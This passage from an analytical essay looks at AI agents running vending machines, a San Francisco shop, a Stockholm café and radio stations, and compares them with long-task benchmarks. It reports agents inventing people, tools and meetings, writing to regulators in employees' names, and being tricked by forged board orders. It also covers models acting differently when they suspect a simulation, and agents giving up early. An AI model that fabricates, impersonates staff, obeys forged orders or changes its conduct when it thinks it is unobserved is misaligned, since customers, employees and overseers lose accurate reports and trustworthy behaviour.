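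Employees persuaded Claudius to issue many discount codes and give away some goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after recording an invented meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

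Anthropic suspects Claudius gave in so easily because of Claude's training as a helpful assistant. This supports the earlier conjecture that chat training makes models poor bargainers, though here customers benefited rather than suppliers.

### Seven machines and a one-dollar truck

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), none of the AI agents running them had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

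One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck and $50 store credits at that price. When a customer asked for 1,000 of the credits, the agent granted $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. The agent estimated that its happy-hour orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought in $40. After a customer questioned whether this was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders.

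The real damage was small because a person had to approve every purchase. The same check stopped people who copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. An agent's bank balance can therefore make its decisions look much better than they were. But these customers were unusually hostile for office vending machines. They tried to trick most of the machines several times a day.

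Models other than Claude also made things up. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. When an Andon Labs employee doubted this, the agent gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Another agent, running on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team and, when asked, made up four names for its members.

### Why the office shop improved

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius did much better. By the end, the business rarely had a losing week and had added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

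It ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, compare prices in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also rewrote the agent's instructions and added two more agents, Seymour Cash as chief executive and Clothius to design and sell merchandise.

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Seymour approved roughly eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence" instead of discussing business. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite having Seymour as chief executive. Clothius was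 more useful, perhaps because it had a separate job and left Claudius to sell food and drinks.

Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. This seems plausible, since the check prevents the mistake that had lost it so much money on metal cubes. But the new models, tools, instructions and colleagues arrived in overlapping stages, and the customers changed as well. Employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had learned nothing. Nobody can say how much each change contributed. Running Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, alongside Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, would have helped separate the effect of the model from that of the tools.

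Some failures in this phase were hard to foresee. An engineer proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January, at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

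### The newsroom machine

Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try both the old and new setups in their newsroom. The reporters quickly manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock (Retail Customer Experience, *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco*, 2026). Accounts of the loss range from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.

Adding a chief executive agent, Seymour, didn't prevent this. Someone produced an official-looking document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed it on, and after the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted it and everything was free again.

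The newsroom result suggests that the profits in phase two depended partly on customers having lost interest in cheating. The agent could still work in an ordinary office, where hardly anyone forges board resolutions to get free snacks. But an agent that can't tell a forged order from a real one needs a person to check its larger decisions.

### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave a much larger job to Luna, an agent running on Claude. Luna got $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood, with the goal of making a profit. Early on, Luna told KTVU that it could do so within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

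Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers. The workers greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the opening, Luna listed growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a book club. It had also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need.

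In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had already written a policy for such cases but did not apply it until someone reminded it, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Recognising such frequent lateness as a problem required no subtle judgement.

By September, $60,000 of the money was left, and revenue was far below what the shop spent on running the model, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk at the counter wasn't allowed to sell him a soda called Olipop. He had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

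A loss of $40,000 in five months is $8,000 a month, and at that rate the money would run out in the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease ends. How badly the loss reflects on Luna depends on whether it includes staff pay. At an assumed, modest wage of $20 an hour, two full-time clerks would cost about $35,000 over the same period. If their pay comes out of the $100,000, most of the loss is an expense that any shop with two clerks would have had, and Luna failed to sell enough to cover it.

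It is also unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that is actually a built-in electrical cover. He still called it a decent manager, because it is flexible when people need time off. The shop's results therefore also depend on his judgement, including about when to ignore Luna's instructions.

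### The café in Stockholm

The café's manager, an agent called Mona, started on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in mid-April 2026. It set up the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and hired two baristas, who receive its instructions over Slack. The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona also charged one customer $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a startup $317 to put its name on a pastry for three months.

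Ordering supplies went much worse. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to buy emergency groceries at higher prices. It placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). More seriously, Mona wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees.

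Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the excess orders on Mona's limited context window, since Mona loses track of old orders once they drop out of it. This would explain ten orders in two days, and perhaps the 3,000 rubber gloves. The excess orders resemble the overpriced repeat orders in *E-Commerce Bench*. Forgetting can't explain why Mona suggested cooking eggs in the high-speed oven, an idea it dropped when the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

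By May, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000. An Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs. Mona's first list of tasks included a $13,000 deposit. If that came out of the budget, it accounts for about 80% of the money spent, and the gloves and tomatoes for only a small part. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) blames needless supplies, which is probably unfair.

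### From Gemini to GPT

Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 in mid-2026, partly because Mona had agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said the café had lost about 6,000 by then, but did not name the currency.

GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, but it could be too strict. When an influencer offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, the agent refused outright. A coffee costs a café very little, so the offer was probably worth accepting even if only a few of those followers lived in Stockholm.

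Petersson thought GPT-5.5 seemed to be doing better, based on a chart of profit that left out fixed costs. However, Gemini had run the café during its launch, when newspaper coverage was bringing in curious visitors. In November, the café was still not making a profit and had fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). If a typical purchase is 80 kronor, which is only a guess, sales in the first two weeks came to about 40 purchases a day. The publicity may explain the whole difference, so the higher takings under Gemini don't show that it was the better manager.

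Tuutti also reports that on many days Mona's token costs match or exceed the café's revenue. Ten purchases at 80 kronor come to about $85. That wouldn't pay a barista for a day, let alone a human manager, so the café's main problem is too few customers, with the cost of the model second.

Longer or different opening hours might bring in more customers. When Andon Labs asked the agent to justify its hours, it analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were best because the café had made no sales outside them, even though it had never been open at other times. A shop makes the same mistake when it treats the number of sandwiches it sold as the number customers wanted. The existing records can't show whether different hours would bring in more sales, but the café could test this by opening an hour earlier for two weeks, at the cost of some extra wages.

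GPT-5.5 could probably have explained this flaw if someone had presented it as a puzzle. If so, it had the statistical knowledge but failed to apply it when a routine question about the café called for it. A coding agent that misunderstands a problem often finds out when a test fails, but nothing in the café's records would have contradicted the agent's answer.

### One event, one shop

A single case can show that a failure is possible. Before these experiments, few people would have thought to test whether an agent would sign an illegal onion contract or write to an official in an employee's name. Researchers can now add such situations to their simulations, as Andon Labs did when it put dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2.

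One event is almost no evidence of how often a model fails. Gemini agreed to a 99% discount once, but it might do so every second time someone asks, or once in a thousand times. Comparing models is even harder, because each managed a different business, or the same business in a different season. Publicity also distorts the results by attracting visitors who want to see the AI or trick it, and it may lead staff to tolerate a manager they would otherwise complain about.

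Many new shops and cafés with human managers also lose money in their first year, so the losses are weaker evidence that models lag than they may seem. To find out whether models lag, someone would have to open several similar shops, give some to models and others to people, and compare their results over time. In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, to other organisations through a waiting list. More deployments would help if the owners also publish the results of those that go badly.

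### When the model knows the customer isn't real

Researchers can repeat a simulation as often as their budget allows, but the model may recognise that it is in a simulation. This is called *simulation awareness*, whether or not the model mentions it. One example is when Claude Fable 5 argued for skipping a simulated customer's refund.

That reasoning is hard to fault, since the customer didn't exist, but the researchers wanted to know how Fable 5 would treat a real one. It might refuse the refund in a simulation and still be fair to real people, or pay it only because it suspects that someone is grading its honesty. Petersson said that Anthropic has also found that its models behave differently the more aware they are of being in a simulation.

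A real shop removes most, but not all, of this uncertainty. Claudius had been told that it communicated by email, but it found that it was using Slack. A model that notices such inconsistencies could conclude that a real business is a test, and then decide that its customers don't matter.

### Copying a real business into a simulation

As a remedy, Andon Labs proposes combining the two approaches. An agent runs a real business for weeks or months and accumulates emails, notes and accounts. The researchers copy all of this at a chosen moment. The copied agent then deals with simulated customers and suppliers, while the original keeps running the real business. The researchers can restart the copy from the same moment as often as they like, or give the history to a different model.

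They first tried this on a radio station. Andon Labs lets several models run stations as businesses, with mixed results. Claude's seems to be the most popular with listeners, and one station sold an advertising slot for $250, but the agents tend to spend money on new songs as soon as it comes in. On one occasion, a listener asked Gemini for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. The researchers copied the situation and replayed the request 25 times with each of four models:

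| Model | Share of runs in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Comparing the real stations could not have shown this. A count of zero doesn't mean a model would never play the song, because a model that played it 11% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of not playing it in 25 runs. In some runs, Gemini played the song even though its reasoning had mentioned the song's history and the need for care.

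Researchers could apply the same method to the café by replaying the request for a 99% discount to Gemini and GPT-5.5, 25 times each, with the same history and customer. They would learn how often each model grants the discount when asked, but not how often real customers ask for one.

Copying works best for single decisions soon after the copy, when models are least suspicious. A test of profit has to run for months, and the agent could become suspicious again after dealing with simulated customers for that long. Its sales would also depend on the simulator's assumptions about what people buy. A second model also inherits notes, prices and mistakes, which might make it look worse or better than if it had run the business from the start.

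Measuring suspicion is difficult too. In a demonstration, Petersson copied Andon Market's agents and asked the copies whether they thought they were in a simulation. He had predicted that unsuspecting agents would give a vague, philosophical answer. One copy instead replied flatly that it was running a very real store, and he took that as a sign that it suspected nothing. If both answers count as evidence that an agent suspects nothing, the question isn't a good test. It would be more convincing to replay decisions the real agent has already made, such as whether to grant particular refunds, and check that the copies decide the same way about as often.

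A copied history also contains only what the real business recorded. A copy of the café could show whether another model would question the opening hours, but not how many people in Stockholm would come in for coffee at six in the morning.

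## Long coding tasks and other professional work

Running a shop takes a long time, has no correct answer and may differ from most of what models practise in training. Shop results by themselves can't show which of these features makes the job hard for models, but results from work that has only some of them can help. For example, if models do well on long tasks that a program can check, length alone can't explain their poor results in shops.

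### Measuring the length of a task

METR, whose data Ord used for his half-life model, measures how long a task an agent can handle. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It corresponds to the half-life in Ord's model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as

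chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. These figures give b ≈ 0.67. An agent with this curve would complete 57% of eight-hour tasks and 31% of 40-hour tasks. If its risk of failure stayed constant during a task, it would complete only 10% of the 40-hour tasks.

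METR counts a task as long only if people couldn't easily divide it among themselves, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Running a shop for a year is partly divisible. Restocking is much the same from day to day, but anyone who took over in July would need to know which suppliers had cheated in March. A person needs a working week to play through a simulated year, but the task may be shorter than that by METR's definition.

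### Software tasks that take a week

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks that includes longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

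The people who ran the MerchantBench store also needed about a week, yet the best model earned only 27% of what they did. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because those in MerchantBench were a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, and at METR's rate of growth their time horizon may have been about half as long. But METR's week is based on how long an experienced professional would take, while the MerchantBench players were beginners, so the store should have been the easier task.

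A week is only a rough figure. METR warned in May that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate from the same period of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them.

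ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A five-day horizon could then be anywhere from about two working days to more than eleven. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

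Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparently successful runs as illegitimate. Long tasks may therefore be hard to check properly even when they have an automatic check.

### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

Tasks of similar length can be easy or nearly impossible for the same agent, so length alone doesn't determine whether it succeeds. METR gives figures for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. Over six runs of each task, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks, but they agreed on about two-thirds.

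*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than those that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising a model's time horizon from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger improvement than raising it from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

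METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields, it found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an agent that can handle a week of programming might manage only an hour of some other job.

METR also found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks. Its own tasks are clean, meaning they are self-contained, clearly specified, and scorable by a program. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Some of their apparent strength at coding therefore comes from counting only what a program can check.

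### Whole programming projects

Models still fail most of the longest coding tasks, even though the results can be checked automatically. SWE-Marathon, from the company Abundant AI, has 20 tasks, each about the size of a whole software project. Some require building a working copy of an existing web application. For these, the benchmark runs fixed tests and also has an agent try out the finished application in a browser. In the talk *SWE-Marathon*, Desai (2026) reported an average of 31 million tokens per attempt and a maximum of 877 million. At the time, the best agent had completed 26% of the tasks.

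Agents often failed because they didn't check their own work properly, declared the task impossible, or stopped too early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up in much the same way in the original Vending-Bench. Agents can evidently give up too soon even on a programming project, where tests make the goal clear and there are no dishonest suppliers.

SWE-Marathon's 26% looks much worse than Claude Opus 5's 93% on ProgramBench, but that 93% is a share of individual tests, and SWE-Marathon counts only finished projects. Android Bench 2.0, Google's test of building and changing Android apps, reports both kinds of score for the same work. It has 30 tasks, such as adding maps to a food-delivery app or moving part of the messaging app Signal to a newer interface toolkit, and each agent tries every task five times. Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives the results for 11 November:

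| Model | Runs that fully solved the task | Average completion | Cost of one run through the 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.0% | 80.9% | $1,575 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.3% | 85.6% | $1,150 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.3% | 82.8% | $100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.0% | 82.2% | $376 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.3% | 83.7% | $184 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is slightly ahead of Sonnet 5.5 on completion, but Sonnet finished far more tasks. With only 30 tasks, though, its true finish rate could be anywhere from 24% to 56%.

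A shop's final balance is more like the completion score, because a shopkeeper who does most things well still earns most of the money. Coding benchmarks that demand complete success are therefore stricter. If MerchantBench also scored runs as pass or fail, for instance by counting only those that matched the human average, every model would probably score close to zero.

### Why Android Bench became harder

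The first version of Android Bench had 100 much smaller tasks, and the best agent solved 91.8% of them, according to Google's *Android Bench*. Google says in its account of the method that the tasks came from real changes to open-source projects, with a median change of 32 lines of code. Both versions test the same kind of programming and use automatic checks, so the drop from 92% to 40% is some of the best available evidence that agents do worse on larger tasks.

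Accumulated errors could produce a drop of this size, but they should spread failures fairly evenly over the large tasks, and Sonnet 5.5's failures were concentrated in half of them. An agent with a 91.8% chance of completing each small change would have a 39% chance of completing eleven in a row. Sonnet 5.5 failed all five attempts on 15 of the 30 tasks and passed 80% of its attempts on the other 15. If every attempt had a 40% chance of success, it would have failed all five on only about two tasks.

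The type of work doesn't explain the pattern either. Sonnet moved Signal's screens for editing a profile to the new toolkit in four of five attempts. It never succeeded with the screens for creating a profile, although it averaged 98% completion on them.

Some of these failures may be due as much to the tests as to the models. On one task, adding a layer to a file manager, the five highest-ranked models all scored 94% or 95% but failed every attempt. They may all have missed a requirement that the instructions left unclear. Another task looks even more suspicious, because four of the five models averaged exactly 11%. However, GPT-6.1 Sol solved it once, so it is possible.

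More reasoning raised the score only slightly. On an earlier leaderboard, Google's *Android Bench 2.0*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.7% of tasks at a cost of $215. The November entry, at the maximum effort setting, cost more than five times as much and solved 37.3%, which is seven more successes in 150 attempts. The extra effort didn't lower the score, although it did when Opus 4.8 ran a vending machine.

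### Short tasks in an office

AutomationBench, the test of office workflows on which Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7, covers business work, but its tasks are much shorter than running a shop for a year. The public version has 47 simulated tools and 600 tasks, 100 in each of six areas of business, according to EvalScope's *AutomationBench*.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) requires the agent to find out for itself how to operate each app and to follow a written policy. Some checks test whether the agent did something it should not have done. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives the example of an agent that emails the whole company to be sure of reaching the right people.

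*What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (Mostly Serious, 2026) reports that the best model completed 9.9% of AutomationBench tasks in April 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 17.4% in June. Scores are this low partly because the agent must get everything right, not because the work is long or lacks checks. With 20 independent checks per task, an agent that passed each one 92% of the time would complete only 19% of tasks.

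AutomationBench also measures a different skill from running a shop, as Fable 5's weak results with a vending machine suggest. A shopkeeper has to decide what the policy should be, whereas an office worker updating a customer record follows one that someone else wrote.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, also uses office work but has people grade it. Professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work, such as a spreadsheet or presentation, with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At first, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December.

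These scores are much higher than AutomationBench's, although no program can mark a presentation right or wrong. So a task can be open-ended without being especially hard for models. The scores may be higher partly because a grader can prefer a good presentation with a small mistake in it, while a single wrong entry fails an AutomationBench task. GDPval also gives the model the documents it needs, and the task ends when the model hands in its work.

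### Work that depends on judgement

METR's November update included some tasks with no automatic check, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many human designs the same researchers would have rejected.

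In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring an argument takes much less time than running a shop, so the result is better evidence that judgement can be difficult even in short tasks.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on work its own staff do. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. Graders marked the results by hand. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt, and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review and improve their output might not have helped much.

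GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of Epoch AI's standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results. Ordinary benchmarks therefore miss something that matters in this work. It doesn't seem to make a model good at running a shop, since Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in Vending-Bench 2.

Models fell short of Epoch AI's employees, who are specialists, whereas in MerchantBench models lost to beginners. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

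The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The models in the 2026 shop simulations all came out later, so this result is weak evidence about them. Many of the projects also require good visual work, which may have been a greater obstacle than their length or lack of a correct answer.

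### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the tasks its own researchers gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if performance depended only on how easily the work can be checked. A program can test at least some serving code, whereas monitoring a training run is more like looking after a shop, since the agent has to notice changes and decide whether they matter. Perhaps monitoring is easier because the measurements arrive quickly and the usual problems are familiar, while serving code has to work with a large private system that wasn't in the model's training data. If so, unfamiliarity is the main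 difficulty, but the percentages alone can't confirm this.

The agents also look much less capable on this work than METR's measurements would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed four times out of five. An extrapolation from METR's data gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes, and Google's is about nine.

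Much of this ratio comes from the extrapolation. METR's May estimate for public models was only 1.5 hours, about seven times OpenAI's figure. The two also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers already know theirs. A task that takes a newcomer three hours and an insider one hour would count as a three-hour task for METR and a one-hour task for OpenAI.

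Some real research tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, whereas METR tries to give its tasks a clear way to succeed. Still, these adjustments would have to be very large to remove the whole difference. Real work seems considerably harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same nominal length, even when much of it is programming.

### Length and ease of checking together

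The table sorts the results by how long each task would take a person and by who judges the work. It leaves out OpenAI's research tasks, which probably include both kinds of checking.

| | A program checks the result | People judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about a working day | Small Android changes: 92% solved. AutomationBench: 17% (June 2026) | GDPval: 71% as good as an expert or better (2025). Philosophical arguments: worse than people |
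| Longer | METR's software tasks: half solved at about a week. Android Bench 2.0: 40%. SWE-Marathon: 26% | Epoch AI's tasks: below its employee standard. METR's test designs: none useful. Remote Labor Index: 2.5% (2025) |

Some of the placements are guesses. Android Bench 2.0 doesn't report how long its tasks take people, and designing a good test or finishing a piece of research at Epoch AI probably takes a person days.

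Researchers have measured the tasks in the left-hand column best, because automatic checks make tests easy to repeat. They are still adding new tests, such as Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, which has 34 tasks and allows an agent 20 hours for each. Success rates vary widely within the column. AutomationBench's short tasks have a lower success rate than some programming tasks that take people a week, so neither length nor a lack of automatic checks can be the only source of difficulty.

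The lower right-hand cell has only three entries, although most managers' work belongs there. The entries use different standards, one is more than a year old, and none shows how a beginner would do. Adding more is expensive because it requires paying some people to do days of work and others to judge it.

A program can calculate a simulated shop's final balance but can't judge the decisions behind it. To test whether this makes shops hard for AI models, researchers could give a coding agent a week-long project and withhold all test results until the end. If its success rate fell sharply, late feedback would be a more likely cause of the gap between coding and running a shop than the length of the task.

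None of these tests measures the effect of unfamiliarity alone, because developers rarely publish how much practice a model had at each kind of work. Google's small Android changes resemble the many public coding problems that developers can use for training, and that similarity might explain the 92% as well as the small size of the changes does. A fairer test would compare familiar and unfamiliar projects of similar length, with checks of similar quality.

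## Scores across successive models

The best average balance on Vending-Bench 2 tripled in a year, from $5,478 in November 2025 to $16,484 in November 2026. But the rise came in jumps, and several newer models earned less than older ones from the same company. All the results below come from runs in which the model had the only machine:

| Approximate date | Model | Average balance | Record at the time |
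|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | yes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | yes |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | yes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (best setting) | $5,787 | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (best setting) | $5,680 | |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | yes |
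| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | probably |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | |

The table is incomplete. 新智元 ranked Fable 5.2 twelfth, so eleven models had higher averages by mid-November, but the table includes only six of them. One of the other five could have beaten Gemini 4 Carbon.

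Scores from the Arena, where models compete at one location, don't belong in this ranking because they are usually lower than solo scores. In Andon Labs' September tests, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Grok's average fell by 25% and Opus 5.5's by 12%, which put Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of Grok in the Arena.

### How well the early trend held up

Early in 2026, the trend line on Andon Labs' leaderboard rose by $693 a month. If we draw a line with that slope from Opus 4.6's score in February, we can compare it with the records that followed:

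| 2026 | Line rising $693 a month | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| April | $9,404 | $10,937 |
| July | $11,483 | $11,182 |
| September | $12,869 | $15,515 |
| November | $14,255 | $16,484 |

The forecast is fairly good, and if anything too low. By September, Andon Labs had raised its estimate to $822 a month. But the record rose unevenly, by only $245 between April and July and then by $4,333 in the next two months. Progress therefore seemed to be slowing in July but speeding up by September.

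Andon Labs reports an R² of 0.95 for its line, where 1 would mean that every point lies exactly on it. The high value is only weak evidence of steady growth, because the line is fitted only to record-setting models. Their scores rise by definition, and almost any rising series gives a high R². For example, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give 0.87 when fitted with a straight line, even though they double each time.

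Record scores also tend to overstate ability. Suppose five equally good models would each average $10,000 over very many runs, but their measured averages have a standard error of $1,200. The highest of the five would be about $11,400 on average. Andon Labs had more than 60 models on its leaderboard by September, so some of the records are probably due partly to luck.

The line also joins models from different companies. Google held the record first, then Anthropic, then OpenAI, and then probably Google again. Progress within one company looks quite different. OpenAI's best score doubled in the five months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money and ended with $35. The next three Grok versions tested ended with $3,887, $9,047 and $10,537.

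### Will Chinese models take the lead?

The separate line that Andon Labs fits to Chinese models rises by $1,047 a month. Andon Labs estimates that these models are about 111 days behind Western models and projects that the two lines will cross in October 2027.

The Western line rises by $822 a month, so its 111-day lead amounts to about $3,000. The Chinese line closes that gap by $225 a month, so it needs a little over 13 months from September 2026 to catch up.

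The $3,000 gap is between two fitted lines, but the best actual models were $7,201 apart in September ($15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $8,314 for GLM-5.2). If that gap narrowed by $225 a month, it would take 32 months to close, until the spring of 2029.

The gap has also grown recently. In a mid-2026 talk, Petersson said Chinese models had improved a lot but the best Western ones were still much better. At the time, GLM-5.2 had 76% of the leader's balance. By September it had 54%, and its successor, GLM-5.3, had scored slightly lower, at $8,164. A single strong Chinese release could narrow the gap, as GPT-6 Astra widened it, so the October 2027 date doesn't mean much.

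Both lines leave out models that lost money. If a group spent months producing unprofitable models before its first profitable one, leaving out that flat start makes its progress look steeper.

### From $8,018 to $63,000

The gap between the best model's score and what a good shopkeeper could earn matters more here. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, but the assumptions behind this are doubtful, and without the assumed supplier discount the figure could be closer to $31,600. If the best score rose by $693 a month from $8,018 in February 2026, it would take about 79 months to reach the full estimate.

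Newer data and a different curve give very different dates:

| Assumption | Reaches $31,600 | Reaches $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $693 a month from February 2026 | December 2028 | September 2032 |
| $822 a month from November 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2031 |
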